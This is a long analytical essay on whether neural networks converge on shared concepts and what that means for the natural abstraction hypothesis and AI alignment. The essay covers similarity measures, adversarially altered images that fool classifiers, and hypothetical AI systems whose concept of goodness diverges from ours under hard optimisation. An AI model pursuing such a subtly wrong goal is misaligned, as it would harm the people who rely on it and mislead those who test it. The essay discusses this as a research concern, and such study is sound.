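The experiment makes it plausible that a shared prediction task increases similarity. But it can't separate the effect of the task from that of the data, because all the predictors learned from the same simulated environments. Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet's isolation to its architecture, but the ResNet-based model was also much worse at most of the tasks. For example, it succeeded 30% of the time in the wall task, compared with 90% for the reference. Its isolation might come from its poor performance, its design or both.

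### Shared data and shared design

Networks may also be alike because people build them the same way and train them on the same data. Shared data almost certainly matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues that identified overlap in data and tasks as causes of similarity. Ziyin and Chuang cite a finding that models trained on completely unrelated data do not match at all.

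Similarity that comes from shared data can still be informative. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects their data, then studying networks is a way to study the structure of the data and of whatever produced it. This doesn't settle whether that structure belongs to the world or to the way people record it. Shared data also doesn't explain which parts of the structure networks pick up, or why an image network and a text network should pick up the same parts.

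Shared design is a more serious challenge, because it could produce similarity without any learning. Usama and Chang compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. They then repeated the comparison on untrained versions with random weights.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
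| Neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models diverge from a common starting point, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared architecture and data.

Calibration could change the CKA comparison. With 800 problems, two unrelated networks would reach a CKA of 0.864 by chance if each network's vectors varied in about 690 directions. That is possible, because these models' vectors have more than a thousand entries, and random weights may spread the problems out more evenly than trained ones. But chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, which would be only about 0.006 for unrelated networks, so the untrained models do agree about which problems are neighbours.

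Untrained networks probably agree because a network with random weights still tends to turn similar inputs into similar vectors. Two problems that share many words or the same format could have similar vectors in almost any untrained language model. Calibration doesn't remove this similarity, because shuffling the inputs only measures how well networks match on unrelated inputs. To find out how much of a match comes from learning, researchers also need to compare untrained networks.

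The result doesn't show that the trained models' similarity is left over from their design. Training might replace agreement about wording with agreement about meaning, and total similarity could still fall. Checking whether trained models have the same neighbours as untrained ones could test this, but Usama and Chang do not report that comparison. The average for trained models also combines layers with very different similarity. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.

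Matches between images and text are much harder to explain in this way. A photograph and its caption share no words or pixels, so random networks have little surface similarity to preserve. In Merullo and colleagues' captioning experiment, an untrained image network almost never led the language model to name the right animal.

Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), which counts against explaining similarity by competence. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. This fits the idea that demanding tasks have fewer solutions, but it also suggests that the idea applies only where the task allows few methods.

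### What each explanation covers

| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tasks, large capacity, simple solutions | Networks have a common best solution, and training favours simple ones | Similarity rises with the number of tasks and the size of the network | Which representation networks share, and how closely they match |
| Similarity equals PMI | One-to-one observations of the same events, contrastive learners, ample data | Images and text give identical similarities | Data that lose information, and models that predict the next word |
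| Identifiability | Exactly equal predictions and enough different outputs | Last layers match up to a linear map | Small differences in prediction (as KL divergence measures them), earlier layers, image–text matches |
| Noise in training | Linear layers, invertible views of the same data, the same outputs | All layers match up to rotation and scale | Nonlinear networks, different outputs, training with weight decay |
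| Weight decay | A linear autoencoder and the same data | Separate runs agree on distances | Different views of the data, and some results in image classifiers |
| Different contrastive objectives | A small idealised world and very large samples | Networks agree on the order of distances but not their sizes | Real image networks, where the prediction failed |
| Shared attributes | All networks use the same list of attributes, with little noise | Neighbours match better than distances, and common words better than rare ones | Why networks use the same attributes |
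| A shared prediction task | The same simulated environments and the same predictor design | Predictors become more alike during training | The separate effects of task and data, and the lack of a steady trend in longer training |
| Shared data | Training sets overlap or record the same things | Similarity falls as the data become less related | Which structure in the data networks learn |
| Shared design | Networks of similar architecture receive the same inputs | Even untrained networks match | Matches between images and text, and what training adds |

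## Does similarity between networks show that their concepts are natural?

Similarity between networks does not by itself show that their concepts are natural. The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that concepts such as "apple" come from the world itself, so that any capable learner would acquire them, whatever its design and training data. Similarity scores measure only how alike the networks' representations are. Even if every capable network represented apples in much the same way, the cause could be shared training data or a shared design.

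### Natural or merely convergent?

Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, built *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* around this distinction. It attributes shared abstractions to shared pressures, like those that gave sharks and dolphins similar bodies. That convergence is limited to vertebrates, because the streamlined body depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they look nothing like sharks. Networks might similarly share a concept only because of some design feature that nobody has thought to vary.

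The comparison comes from an earlier essay by Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, which pointed out that a widespread trait need not be convergent. Many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Their success shows that hooves do no great harm, but separate evolution in many lineages would be much stronger evidence that hooves are uniquely useful. Neural networks have something like common ancestors too, since engineers reuse one another's designs and datasets.

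Kulveit expects some concepts to be shared much more widely than others. Aliens in our universe would have arithmetic, geometry and some idea of an object. If they also lived at about our size, they would probably distinguish solids from liquids and have a concept of a container. They would have concepts of apples, chairs and money only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. Physical learners have limited memory and energy, so the most widely shared concepts should be the ones that save the most memory. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, while describing it as an object takes only a few, such as its position and momentum.

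A commenter under the essay doubted that natural and convergent abstractions differ. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and space, and that nearly every learner faces both. On this view, a concept that emerges from these two pressures alone is natural in any useful sense. The commenter conceded that if learners had to share more than these pressures to arrive at the same concepts, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many pressures a typical concept depends on, and less about definitions.

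The shark comparison also partly supports Wentworth's side. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who know nothing of our physics but have simplified models of our animals and some of their evolutionary history. They guess that the aliens could work out a fair amount of physics from the cases of convergence, because a shark's shape partly reflects the properties of water. Convergence can therefore be evidence about the world. But without the evolutionary history, the aliens could not tell the case of sharks and dolphins from the case of hooves.

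### Agreement that holds only on ordinary pictures

Kulveit's main example of a hidden dependence on design comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier and a person agree that a photograph shows an apple. Someone then alters the pixels very slightly, choosing the changes that make the classifier most confident that the picture shows a toaster. The person still sees an apple, with faint noise, but the classifier now confidently labels it a toaster. The classifier's concept of a toaster is therefore not quite the same as the human one, although the two pick out nearly the same things in ordinary photographs.

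In work that Kulveit describes, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each picture at different resolutions and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. A cloud altered to be classified as a mountain gained a dark outline, and its white pixels became snow. An elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur turned green and grew spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet photographs do converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their design includes some constraint like this.

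A defender of natural abstractions could reply that the better classifier moved towards human concepts, as the hypothesis predicts, and that the ordinary one had learned a crude substitute. The example fits both readings, but it does reveal a gap in the similarity evidence. Nearly all the scores in earlier sections come from ordinary photographs and captions, on which the two concepts of a toaster agree. The theorems about natural latents don't close this gap. They assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, and doctored photographs are so rare in ordinary data that two models could agree almost perfectly and still treat the doctored ones differently.

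Kulveit cares about this mainly because of moral concepts. Some people think that Claude Opus 3, a model made by Anthropic, has learned a general and possibly natural concept of goodness. If the concept is convergent only under narrow conditions, a model's idea of goodness could match ours in nearly every familiar case but differ from ours once the model optimises hard for it, as happened with the toaster. The commenter who questioned Kulveit's distinction also guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another suggested that intelligent primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated members converge on it, but that intelligent insects with a different social structure might not.

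### The case that concepts lie in the world

Wentworth defines a natural latent in terms of the observed parts and their probabilities, without reference to the learner's goals, sense organs or training method. So if two agents make the same predictions, as Wentworth and Lorell assume, a natural latent exists for both or for neither, however differently they are built.

For example, the typical genome of a tree species is approximately a natural latent over the trees of that species, because once we know it, we learn little about one tree from the details of another, and we can estimate it from any reasonably large sample of the trees. People could tell that trees of one species had something in common long before anyone knew about DNA. On this view, they discovered a resemblance that already existed among the trees rather than imposing the concept of the species on them.

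The mathematical part of the argument is strong, but its probabilities belong to the agents' models, so they describe the world only if the agents predict it well. Also, even if a natural latent exists, a learner won't necessarily use it, as explained in the section on natural latents.

### Does every concept depend on the observer?

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood (2024) argues the opposite, that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. In one example, two systems explore the same world through cameras that are identical except that the first records in colour and the second in black and white. Only the first system will have a concept of blue. Defenders of natural abstractions would presumably reply that this example doesn't count, because the systems receive different information.

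Harwood's other main example is a game on a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, A could store separate instructions for each pixel, which takes 72 rules. Under pressure to use a short program, A would instead learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and need only four rules, plus definitions of the two halves. Player B differs only in scoring for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the inner 4 × 4 square. B would learn "rim" and "inner square" instead of the halves.

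Learners apparently need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to share abstractions. Harwood warns that continuing to add such conditions will eventually reduce the hypothesis to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

The first commenter under the essay fully accepted only one of the four conditions, that learners need mostly the same environment. The commenter argued that different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it, since people can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful once they could study them. Different goals shouldn't prevent it either, as long as they reward general-purpose ability and the learner attains it. The commenter named a lack of convergence among learners with different goals and constraints as one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis, but accepted, as Wentworth did when answering about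 snow, that weaker learners may have only part of the shared set.

The same discussion gave a reason why capable learners would use natural abstractions. A learner can avoid them by simulating every particle, which gives correct answers but takes an enormous amount of computation. It can also use a summary that doesn't fit the world, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. According to the reply, "reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions". This is plausible, and Harwood found it clarifying, but nobody in the discussion offered a proof.

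The pixel game is less damaging to the theory of natural latents than it first appears. If each game starts with every pixel coloured at random, independently of the others, then no part of the board carries information about any other part. The only natural latent is then a constant, so the theory implies, as Harwood claims, that neither "top half" nor "rim" is natural in that world. The game does show that a learner can need concepts that are not natural. Another commenter added that if both players used the same board, A would have to learn "rim" and "inner square" to predict B. Goals can become part of the environment in this way, and many of people's concepts describe the behaviour of other people.

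*An Ontology of Representations* extends the objection to physics, the source of Wentworth's favourite example. To calculate the entropy of a gas in Boltzmann's way, a physicist divides the possible positions and velocities of the molecules into cells and counts the cells that fit a given large-scale description. The motion of the molecules does not determine how to draw the cells. Gibbs's definition of entropy needs no cells, but entropy defined his way never increases. The essay concludes that even the large-scale variables of a gas depend partly on an observer's choices.

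This is a fair point about entropy, but it bears less directly on natural latents, whose definition doesn't involve cells. Temperature very nearly mediates between distant chunks of gas for every observer whose measurements have limited precision, however they draw the cells. The essay also notes that a gas of photons has a temperature, just as a gas of molecules does, which makes it hard to identify temperature with one microscopic property. A natural latent is defined by what it does, so it can be made of different things in different systems.

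The observer still chooses what to measure. In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader argued that clusters exist only relative to a choice of dimensions, since colours that are close together in one standard coordinate system can be far apart in another. A second reader replied that information theory avoids this problem. If points in a plane come from two groups, warping the plane smoothly and reversibly may make the visible clusters disappear, but the two groups can still be recovered from the data. This is correct for reversible changes, which preserve the information shared between observables. But converting a colour picture to black and white is not reversible, so the reply doesn't help with Harwood's two cameras.

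*An Ontology of Representations* raises a second objection, which current evidence answers less well. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people decide what to photograph, describe and keep. Collections of photographs and collections of text are therefore products of the same human interests. The essay suggests that networks trained only on simulations of quantum systems, or only on cosmological data, might arrive at concepts with no obvious counterpart in ours. It also warns against generalising from edge detectors, which are close to mathematically optimal for encoding small patches of an image, to concepts such as "dog", which are not known to be optimal for anything. These are still predictions, but the usual comparisons between image and text networks can't test them.

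### What is a representation about?

Even a perfect similarity score would not establish what the matching representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain this with a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a system enters some internal state whenever it sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. Correlation alone can't determine which is right, or whether the state represents the dog or the pattern of light the dog reflects. Finding a second system that matches the first exactly doesn't settle either question, because it responds to the same dogs, horses and light.

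This problem seems separate from Gröger and colleagues' finding about chance matches, although Landau and Keren suggest that the finding may be a practical consequence of it. Calibration can remove chance matches, but two networks that match far above chance could both still be ambiguous between "dog" and "dog, or horse in poor light".

Many philosophers answer Fodor by looking at what a state is for. In teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and in the classical versions this function comes from evolution. As an objection, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no evolutionary history, so on the classical versions its thoughts would be about nothing. The same problem arises for language models, which have no evolutionary history either. Nicholas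 Shea's version also allows functions to arise through learning and feedback, so trained networks would qualify. Landau and Keren accordingly recommend studying which later parts of a network use a representation, and what they use it for. Experiments that change a feature and observe the effect on the output, like the one that transferred flattery from Llama to Qwen, come closer to this than any similarity score.

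The theory of natural latents could narrow down the possible interpretations of what a network represents. Let X₁ be a photograph of an animal and X₂ a recording of the sound it makes. We can learn little about the pattern of reflected light from the recording, so that pattern is not redundant over the two. The kind of animal is nearly redundant, because we can usually identify it from either one, and a bark can identify a dog even when the photograph is poorly lit. Requiring redundancy rules out some interpretations, but it doesn't settle what a particular network represents, since the network may still respond only to the light.

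Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that representations of text, images, sound and brain activity share a structure. Among other results, they cite a method by Schnaus and colleagues that sorted pictures into ten classes by matching the geometry of image and language networks, without labelled examples. It was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But Ramidi and Scharp distinguish the claim that a shared structure exists from the claims that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues.

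Dragons are the simplest counterexample to the claim that concepts are natural if networks share them. The English word "dragon" has nearly the same neighbours as its Portuguese translation, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, but dragons don't exist. Warmth is another counterexample, because the same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water, so some of our descriptions are partly about us.

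Ramidi and Scharp also use a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" sounds artificial, but someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need an equally artificial definition of "green". Ramidi and Scharp conclude that our ordinary words might look just as contrived from the standpoint of fundamental physics. Goodman's example also creates a problem for similarity scores, because a learner with the concept "green" and one with "grue" could match perfectly on every input collected before 2050.

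Their own explanation is that things which occur together in human experience also occur together in what people write and photograph. Someone describing a hike will probably mention mountains and trails, and a photo of the hike will probably show both. *Reality and Practice* (2026) reaches a similar view from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that overlapping resemblances can hold a category together even when its members don't all share a single property. On this reading, networks converge on a system of human practices as it stands at one moment, under the constraints of the physical world.

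These arguments work well against the idea that networks are discovering the fundamental level of reality, but much less well against Wentworth, who doesn't claim that natural abstractions are fundamental. Temperature, for example, isn't fundamental, and "dragon" could be a natural latent over stories and pictures, which are also part of the world. But if most shared concepts are natural only within human culture, a learner that doesn't need to predict human culture has no reason to acquire them.

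### How much should agreement change our minds?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters so much which learners agree. Suppose we start out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 that a concept is natural (N) and 0.5 that it is merely convergent among similar learners (C). After observing some agreement E, Bayes' rule gives

P(N | E) = P(E | N) · P(N) / [P(E | N) · P(N) + P(E | C) · P(C)]

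Suppose first that the networks that agree share much of their data and design. Agreement is then very likely if the concept is natural, say 0.9, but nearly as likely if it isn't, say 0.8. Observing it raises the probability that the concept is natural only from 0.5 to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53.

Now suppose that the learners share very little. The probability that they agree is then lower even if the concept is natural, say 0.7, and only, say, 0.1 if it isn't. The probability that the concept is natural, given that they agree, rises to 0.35/0.40, or 0.875.

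| Learners that agree | P(E \| N) | P(E \| C) | Probability that the concept is natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share data and design | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Share very little | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.875 |

Ten observations of the first kind would raise the probability to about 0.76 if they were independent, but they wouldn't be. If shared data caused the first match, it probably caused the other nine, so together they would raise the probability by less than that. If learners that share very little failed to agree, however, the probability would fall to 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. Comparing such learners is therefore the sort of test Harwood asked for, one whose result could count against the hypothesis.

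### Comparisons with brains and human judgements

Brains differ from artificial networks in their materials and in how they learn, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence of the second kind. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans from functional MRI. Twenty-two of them used roughly the same method:

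1. Scan people while they read, listen to or watch something, and give the same material to a model.
2. Train a linear map that predicts the scan from the model's activations.
3. Score the model by how well the predictions correlate with the real scans.

The review concludes that the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. Several studies found higher scores for larger models, and one found that the score rises with the logarithm of model size. Another found that some similarity remains after controlling for information about individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word.

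The trend with size may be partly an artefact, because larger models have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to work with. When Lin and colleagues counted only what untrained models of the same design and vector length could not explain, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. So the evidence that language models and brains have something in common is stronger than the evidence that they grow more alike as models improve.

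The similarity may also come from a shared source. Human brains produced the text that language models learn from, so a model that organises words as a reader's brain does may have learned the brain's categories from that text.

The same applies to most comparisons with human judgements. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. The judgements came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, which also processes images. For each source, the researchers found 66 dimensions that accounted for the judgements, many of them easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal. The models' dimensions closely resembled the human ones. But both models had learned from an enormous amount of human description, so they could agree with people because they had learned how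 people classify things.

Cichy and colleagues compared human brain activity with recordings from single neurons in macaques, which don't learn from captions. Both species saw the same 92 pictures of objects, and their neural responses arranged the pictures in similar ways between about 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared. But humans and macaques inherited much of their visual system from the same ancestors, so they may have inherited this similarity rather than developed it independently.

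Smell provides a more direct comparison between human concepts and the world. Kumar and colleagues found that chemically similar molecules tend to attract similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program predicted these descriptions from chemical properties alone with a score of 0.7–0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human categories of smell therefore partly follow real chemical differences. But the program learned the categories from human labels, so the study doesn't show whether a learner without a human nose would have drawn the same boundaries.

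None of these comparisons justifies putting the chance of agreement as low as 0.1 when a concept is merely convergent. If that chance were 0.5 for language models and human brains, and the chance for natural concepts stayed at 0.7, the probability that a shared concept is natural would rise only from 0.5 to 0.58.

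## Do the findings make the theory redundant, better motivated or more urgent?

Agreement between networks is weak evidence that their concepts are natural, but people may not need to know whether a concept is natural if they can measure the agreement and use it.

### Why prove what you can measure?

One argument that the theory is redundant is that other methods already do what people would use it for. Researchers can test whether two systems share a concept by comparing them on the same inputs. They can also train a translator to convert one system's vectors into another's, as Jha and colleagues did without any matched examples. Engineers can run a trained translator, whereas the function guaranteed by the theorem about natural latents may be too complicated to use. Other theories also explain parts of the similarity without natural latents.

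This works well if the systems already exist, if people use them on the kinds of input the testers tried, and if nobody is searching for cases where the match fails. If any of these conditions does not hold, a good test record is worth much less.

Suppose an auditor checks a concept on 3,000 inputs and two systems agree every time. If they disagreed on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, but over a million decisions the systems could still disagree nearly a thousand times. This conclusion also covers only inputs like those the auditor sampled. One of the vec2vec translators, for example, worked well on familiar text but almost never found the right passage among medical records.

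Unlike tests, the theorem can cover systems that nobody has built, because it applies to any latent Bob might use that meets its conditions. Wentworth and Lorell apply this to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything the two parts have in common. If the old theory's concept is a natural latent over those parts, it must be a function of the new theory's latent variables. A scientist could check today whether the old concept is a natural latent, before anyone has thought of the new theory.

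The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the problem of optimisation with a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the designers had ensured zero mutual information instead, the adversary could not have recovered any information, however clever the method.

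An invented example shows how the two requirements differ. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be X². Their correlation is zero, because X² is the same for 1 and −1. But anyone who sees the leaked signal learns whether X is zero, which gives them 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in X. Like this correlation, a similarity score measures only one kind of relationship.

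The natural latent theorem doesn't fully protect against optimisation either. In practice its conditions hold only approximately, and it then limits errors only on average. Suppose it guarantees that Bob's latent leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Bob's latent could then determine Alice's in 99% of cases and leave it as uncertain as a coin toss in the other 1%. This is harmless if the cases arise at random, but an optimiser may select the 1%. So the reply to the redundancy argument is strongest for systems that don't exist yet, and weaker for strong optimisation unless the theorem's conditions hold exactly.

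Theory and measurement could also work together. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes what an interpretability researcher could learn about Bob's network, which models the same numbers as Alice's biased-die model. The example takes the first 100 numbers as X₁ and the next 100 as X₂, and treats the bias as approximately natural over them.

- If some activations mediate between the two batches, they must encode the bias, perhaps along with much else.
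- If the researcher can estimate some activations accurately from either batch alone, the bias must determine them. They may contain less than the bias does, such as only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up.
- If some activations pass both tests, they and the bias determine each other.

The researcher would only need to test two properties of the network, rather than train a translator or find the bias by guesswork. That would be a real addition to existing methods, but the testing would be difficult. Checking whether two batches of data are independent given thousands of activations takes an enormous amount of data unless the activations have a simple structure.

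### How well does the evidence motivate the theory?

Wentworth and Lorell use the findings to motivate the theory. They think convergence between people, between people and AI systems, and between different AI systems is largely the default, but that there is no guarantee of it.

Their example of shared human concepts is that babies learn words from a few labelled objects. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide 1,000 objects into those that a word applies to and those that it doesn't. Each labelled object rules out half the remaining possibilities, so five still leave 2⁹⁹⁵. A child who understands the word after five examples must have started with a very short list of candidates, much the same as the parents' list. This is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words, but people also share a type of brain, so it doesn't show that a different kind of mind would have the same list.

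The evidence about AI systems is narrower than Wentworth and Lorell's summary suggests. As evidence that people and AI systems share concepts, they cite Cunningham and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find intelligible features in language models. Other experiments found that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can share fewer than half of their features, and that even a random network's features can be given plausible explanations. Many of the features are intelligible, but that doesn't establish that they are the network's own concepts.

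Wentworth and Lorell cite a company's blog post about combining fine-tuned language models as evidence that grafting and merging work. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for some purpose, and engineers usually merge models that were fine-tuned from the same original. Because these models share an ancestor, the compatibility of their parts is weak evidence, like hooves in the comparison with evolution. Grafting between separately trained networks would be better evidence, although a graft can succeed for reasons other than similarity between the networks.

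Huh and colleagues' study is the most relevant of these sources, because it compared networks trained on different kinds of data. Better measurements have since found only modest similarity between image and text networks, mainly in which inputs they represent as related.

Wentworth had expressed doubts about this kind of evidence shortly before the paper appeared. In *E. G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, Blee-Goldman asked Wentworth whether the vec2vec paper was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth answered, in a comment that also appears in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, that it is evidence in the technical sense, since it makes the hypothesis more probable. But Wentworth assumes by default that researchers who publish experimental machine-learning papers are not measuring what they think they are, and so considers it best to treat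 such a paper as "probably irrelevant".

That policy is hard to reconcile with describing the evidence for convergence as "ample" a few months later. Many weak pieces of evidence add up only if their errors are independent, and similarity studies tend to share methods, models and test data. If Wentworth's default is right, Huh and colleagues' study should also count for little, and the paper's case then depends mostly on its evidence from human language, which is that people understand one another.

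The findings are still a reason to want a theory of abstraction, and partial convergence may be a better reason than complete convergence would have been. Some pairs of networks match closely and others hardly match, and nobody can predict which. If all networks always shared all their concepts, there would be no such variation to explain. The variation is a reason to look for some explanation, but it doesn't favour natural latents over an account based on training or on shared human data.

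Wentworth also has an argument for working on theory that doesn't depend on convergence. According to *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly statements of research strategy, engineering usually works well in fields whose foundations people already understand, and trial and error usually fails until theory has narrowed the search. Neural networks are a counterexample, since engineers improved them enormously while theorists were still struggling to explain why training works. But those engineers had a score they could use to check immediately whether a change had helped. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an AI system's concept of harm matches ours in situations that haven't come up yet, so the argument is more convincing for that problem.

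### When partial agreement invites trust

One argument is that the findings make a theory of abstraction more urgent, because people may start using AI systems' concepts to control those systems once the concepts match ours well enough, without knowing where the match ends. Nobody would try this if the concepts were entirely alien, and it would be safe if they were exactly ours, so evidence that agreement is only partial makes the theory more urgent still.

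Kulveit describes one case of this danger, a concept of goodness that matches ours until a system optimises hard for it. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit admits not knowing whether AI systems have learned such a fragile concept or a truly natural one, and worries that people lack concepts precise enough to tell the difference. One reader asked how we could find out whether a language model's concept of good differs from ours "before handing over our fate to them".

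This kind of failure can happen without an adversary. Kulveit points out that if you adjust an image to make an ordinary classifier as confident as possible that it shows an apple, you get something that people wouldn't call a good picture of an apple. A system that pursues a slightly wrong concept of "healthy" or "honest" might similarly produce something that people wouldn't call healthy or honest.

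A commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thinks AI systems' concepts will probably match human ones noticeably where they serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find one for electrons. The commenter expects more divergence the more the concepts concern actions and what one can do with things. If that is right, the concepts that are easiest to test are the ones most likely to match, and success with them could give people false confidence about the rest. *An Ontology of Representations* finds "pervasive optimism" among interpretability and AI safety researchers, and argues that alignment doesn't become easier merely because networks converge.

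For this to make the theory of natural latents urgent, though, the theory would have to locate the boundary. At present it can't, because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and the boundary may lie where their predictions start to differ. In the discussion under the 2025 paper, a reader considered a stronger theorem that tolerated small differences in prediction. Under such a theorem, if a superintelligent system was not much better than humanity at predicting some part of the world, its latent variables for that part would have to encode ours. This would be very useful, because predictive accuracy is much easier to measure than hidden concepts. One author confirmed the reasoning but replied that the theorems do not tolerate such differences in general. A version for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program,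 does tolerate them, but no real system can carry out that method.

A commenter under *The Plan* also doubted the programme's direction, arguing that Wentworth and Lorell have jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake for which Francis Bacon criticised the followers of Aristotle. The commenter would rather study particular words in detail, then similar words, and generalise slowly. They also think that "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" depend on having a human kind of mind, so these concepts might not be natural to an AI system at all. If so, a complete theory of natural latents could leave out many of the concepts that people most want AI systems to share.

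Urgency can even be a reason to do other work before the theory. Researchers can already test concepts on doctored images, on unfamiliar kinds of text and on inputs that separate features that usually occur together, such as colour and shape. These tests give no guarantee, but they produce results now. Wentworth thinks a shortage of time favours the opposite choice. In *The Plan*, he accepts that AI systems may have to do some of the research, but predicts that the main limit will be how well people can tell real progress from plausible nonsense, and he intends to keep working on the foundations until very late. The proof that Lorell completed with AI models this year is encouraging because a computer can check a proof, though not whether the definitions capture what people mean by a concept.

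### Is the theory about today's networks at all?

A reader of the 2025 paper asked how its results might help with AI safety. Wentworth or Lorell, most likely Wentworth, replied that anyone who tries to apply them directly to language models is "probably very deeply confused about natural abstractions and also language", as well as about intelligence in general. This attribution is an inference from the reply, which describes the research team's plans as "our decisions" and refers the reader to *The Plan*, a series Wentworth writes.

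Neural networks can still provide evidence that different learners often share concepts, even if the mathematics is nowhere near ready to identify a particular concept inside a particular network. Wentworth and Lorell also write that why many kinds of mind converge was not the main focus of their paper. They mainly wanted to know what Alice can guarantee about Bob, and measuring existing networks can't answer that.

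The remark is harder to reconcile with *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, which uses a neural network's activations as its running example, lists interpretability as the first application, and mentions models that generate text much as people do. The word "directly" may explain the difference. The same essay calls natural latents a low-level tool and says that everyday concepts, such as cars or rolling, will probably require more complicated structures built from several of them. On that reading, someone who searches a language model for a single natural latent called "car" skips most of the work, which is finding several latents and how they combine.

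Wentworth's more recent plans do include networks. *The Plan* divides the research into a "territory-first" and a "mind-first" prong. The territory-first prong looks for properties of physical systems, such as chaos in a gas, that make one summary better than others. The mind-first prong would go roughly as follows:

1. Train a network on data from real physical systems, ideally images or video.
2. Work out what it represents and in what form.
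3. Repeat this with other designs and datasets, and look for what stays the same.
4. Find general laws for how patterns in the data end up inside a network, then use them to learn about the abstractions in the world.

This is close to what convergence researchers already do, so networks are relevant to the programme after all. Wentworth's preference for images or video suggests that the objection is partly to language as data. *The Plan* doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the observed parts of a text are words. Two paragraphs may share a topic, a style or an author, and getting from any of these to an object such as a tree takes further steps.

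If language models are such poor subjects, however, results from them are also weak evidence for convergence. Cunningham and colleagues studied language models, the blog post on merging is about language models, and language models are one side of Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and text. The two positions are consistent, but holding both weakens the paper's case for convergence.

If the theory is aimed at something else, experiments on current networks don't make it redundant, because they don't address its main question. For the same reason, they can't support it much. This view also leaves a practical worry, because language models are central to the AI systems that people now use and may soon have to trust.

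### How the value of a guarantee depends on convergence

The four answers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how complete and how robust convergence is. A rough model makes this easier to see. Suppose people would like to rely on N concepts when they check or control an AI system. Let s be the share of those concepts that match in ordinary tests, and let r be the share of the matching concepts that would still match in new conditions. If people rely on every concept that passes the tests, then

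hidden failures = N · s · (1 − r)

With 100 concepts and invented values for s and r, the results are as follows.

| | Matches usually last (r = 0.99) | Matches often break (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Most concepts match in tests (s = 0.9) | 0.9 hidden failures | 36 hidden failures |
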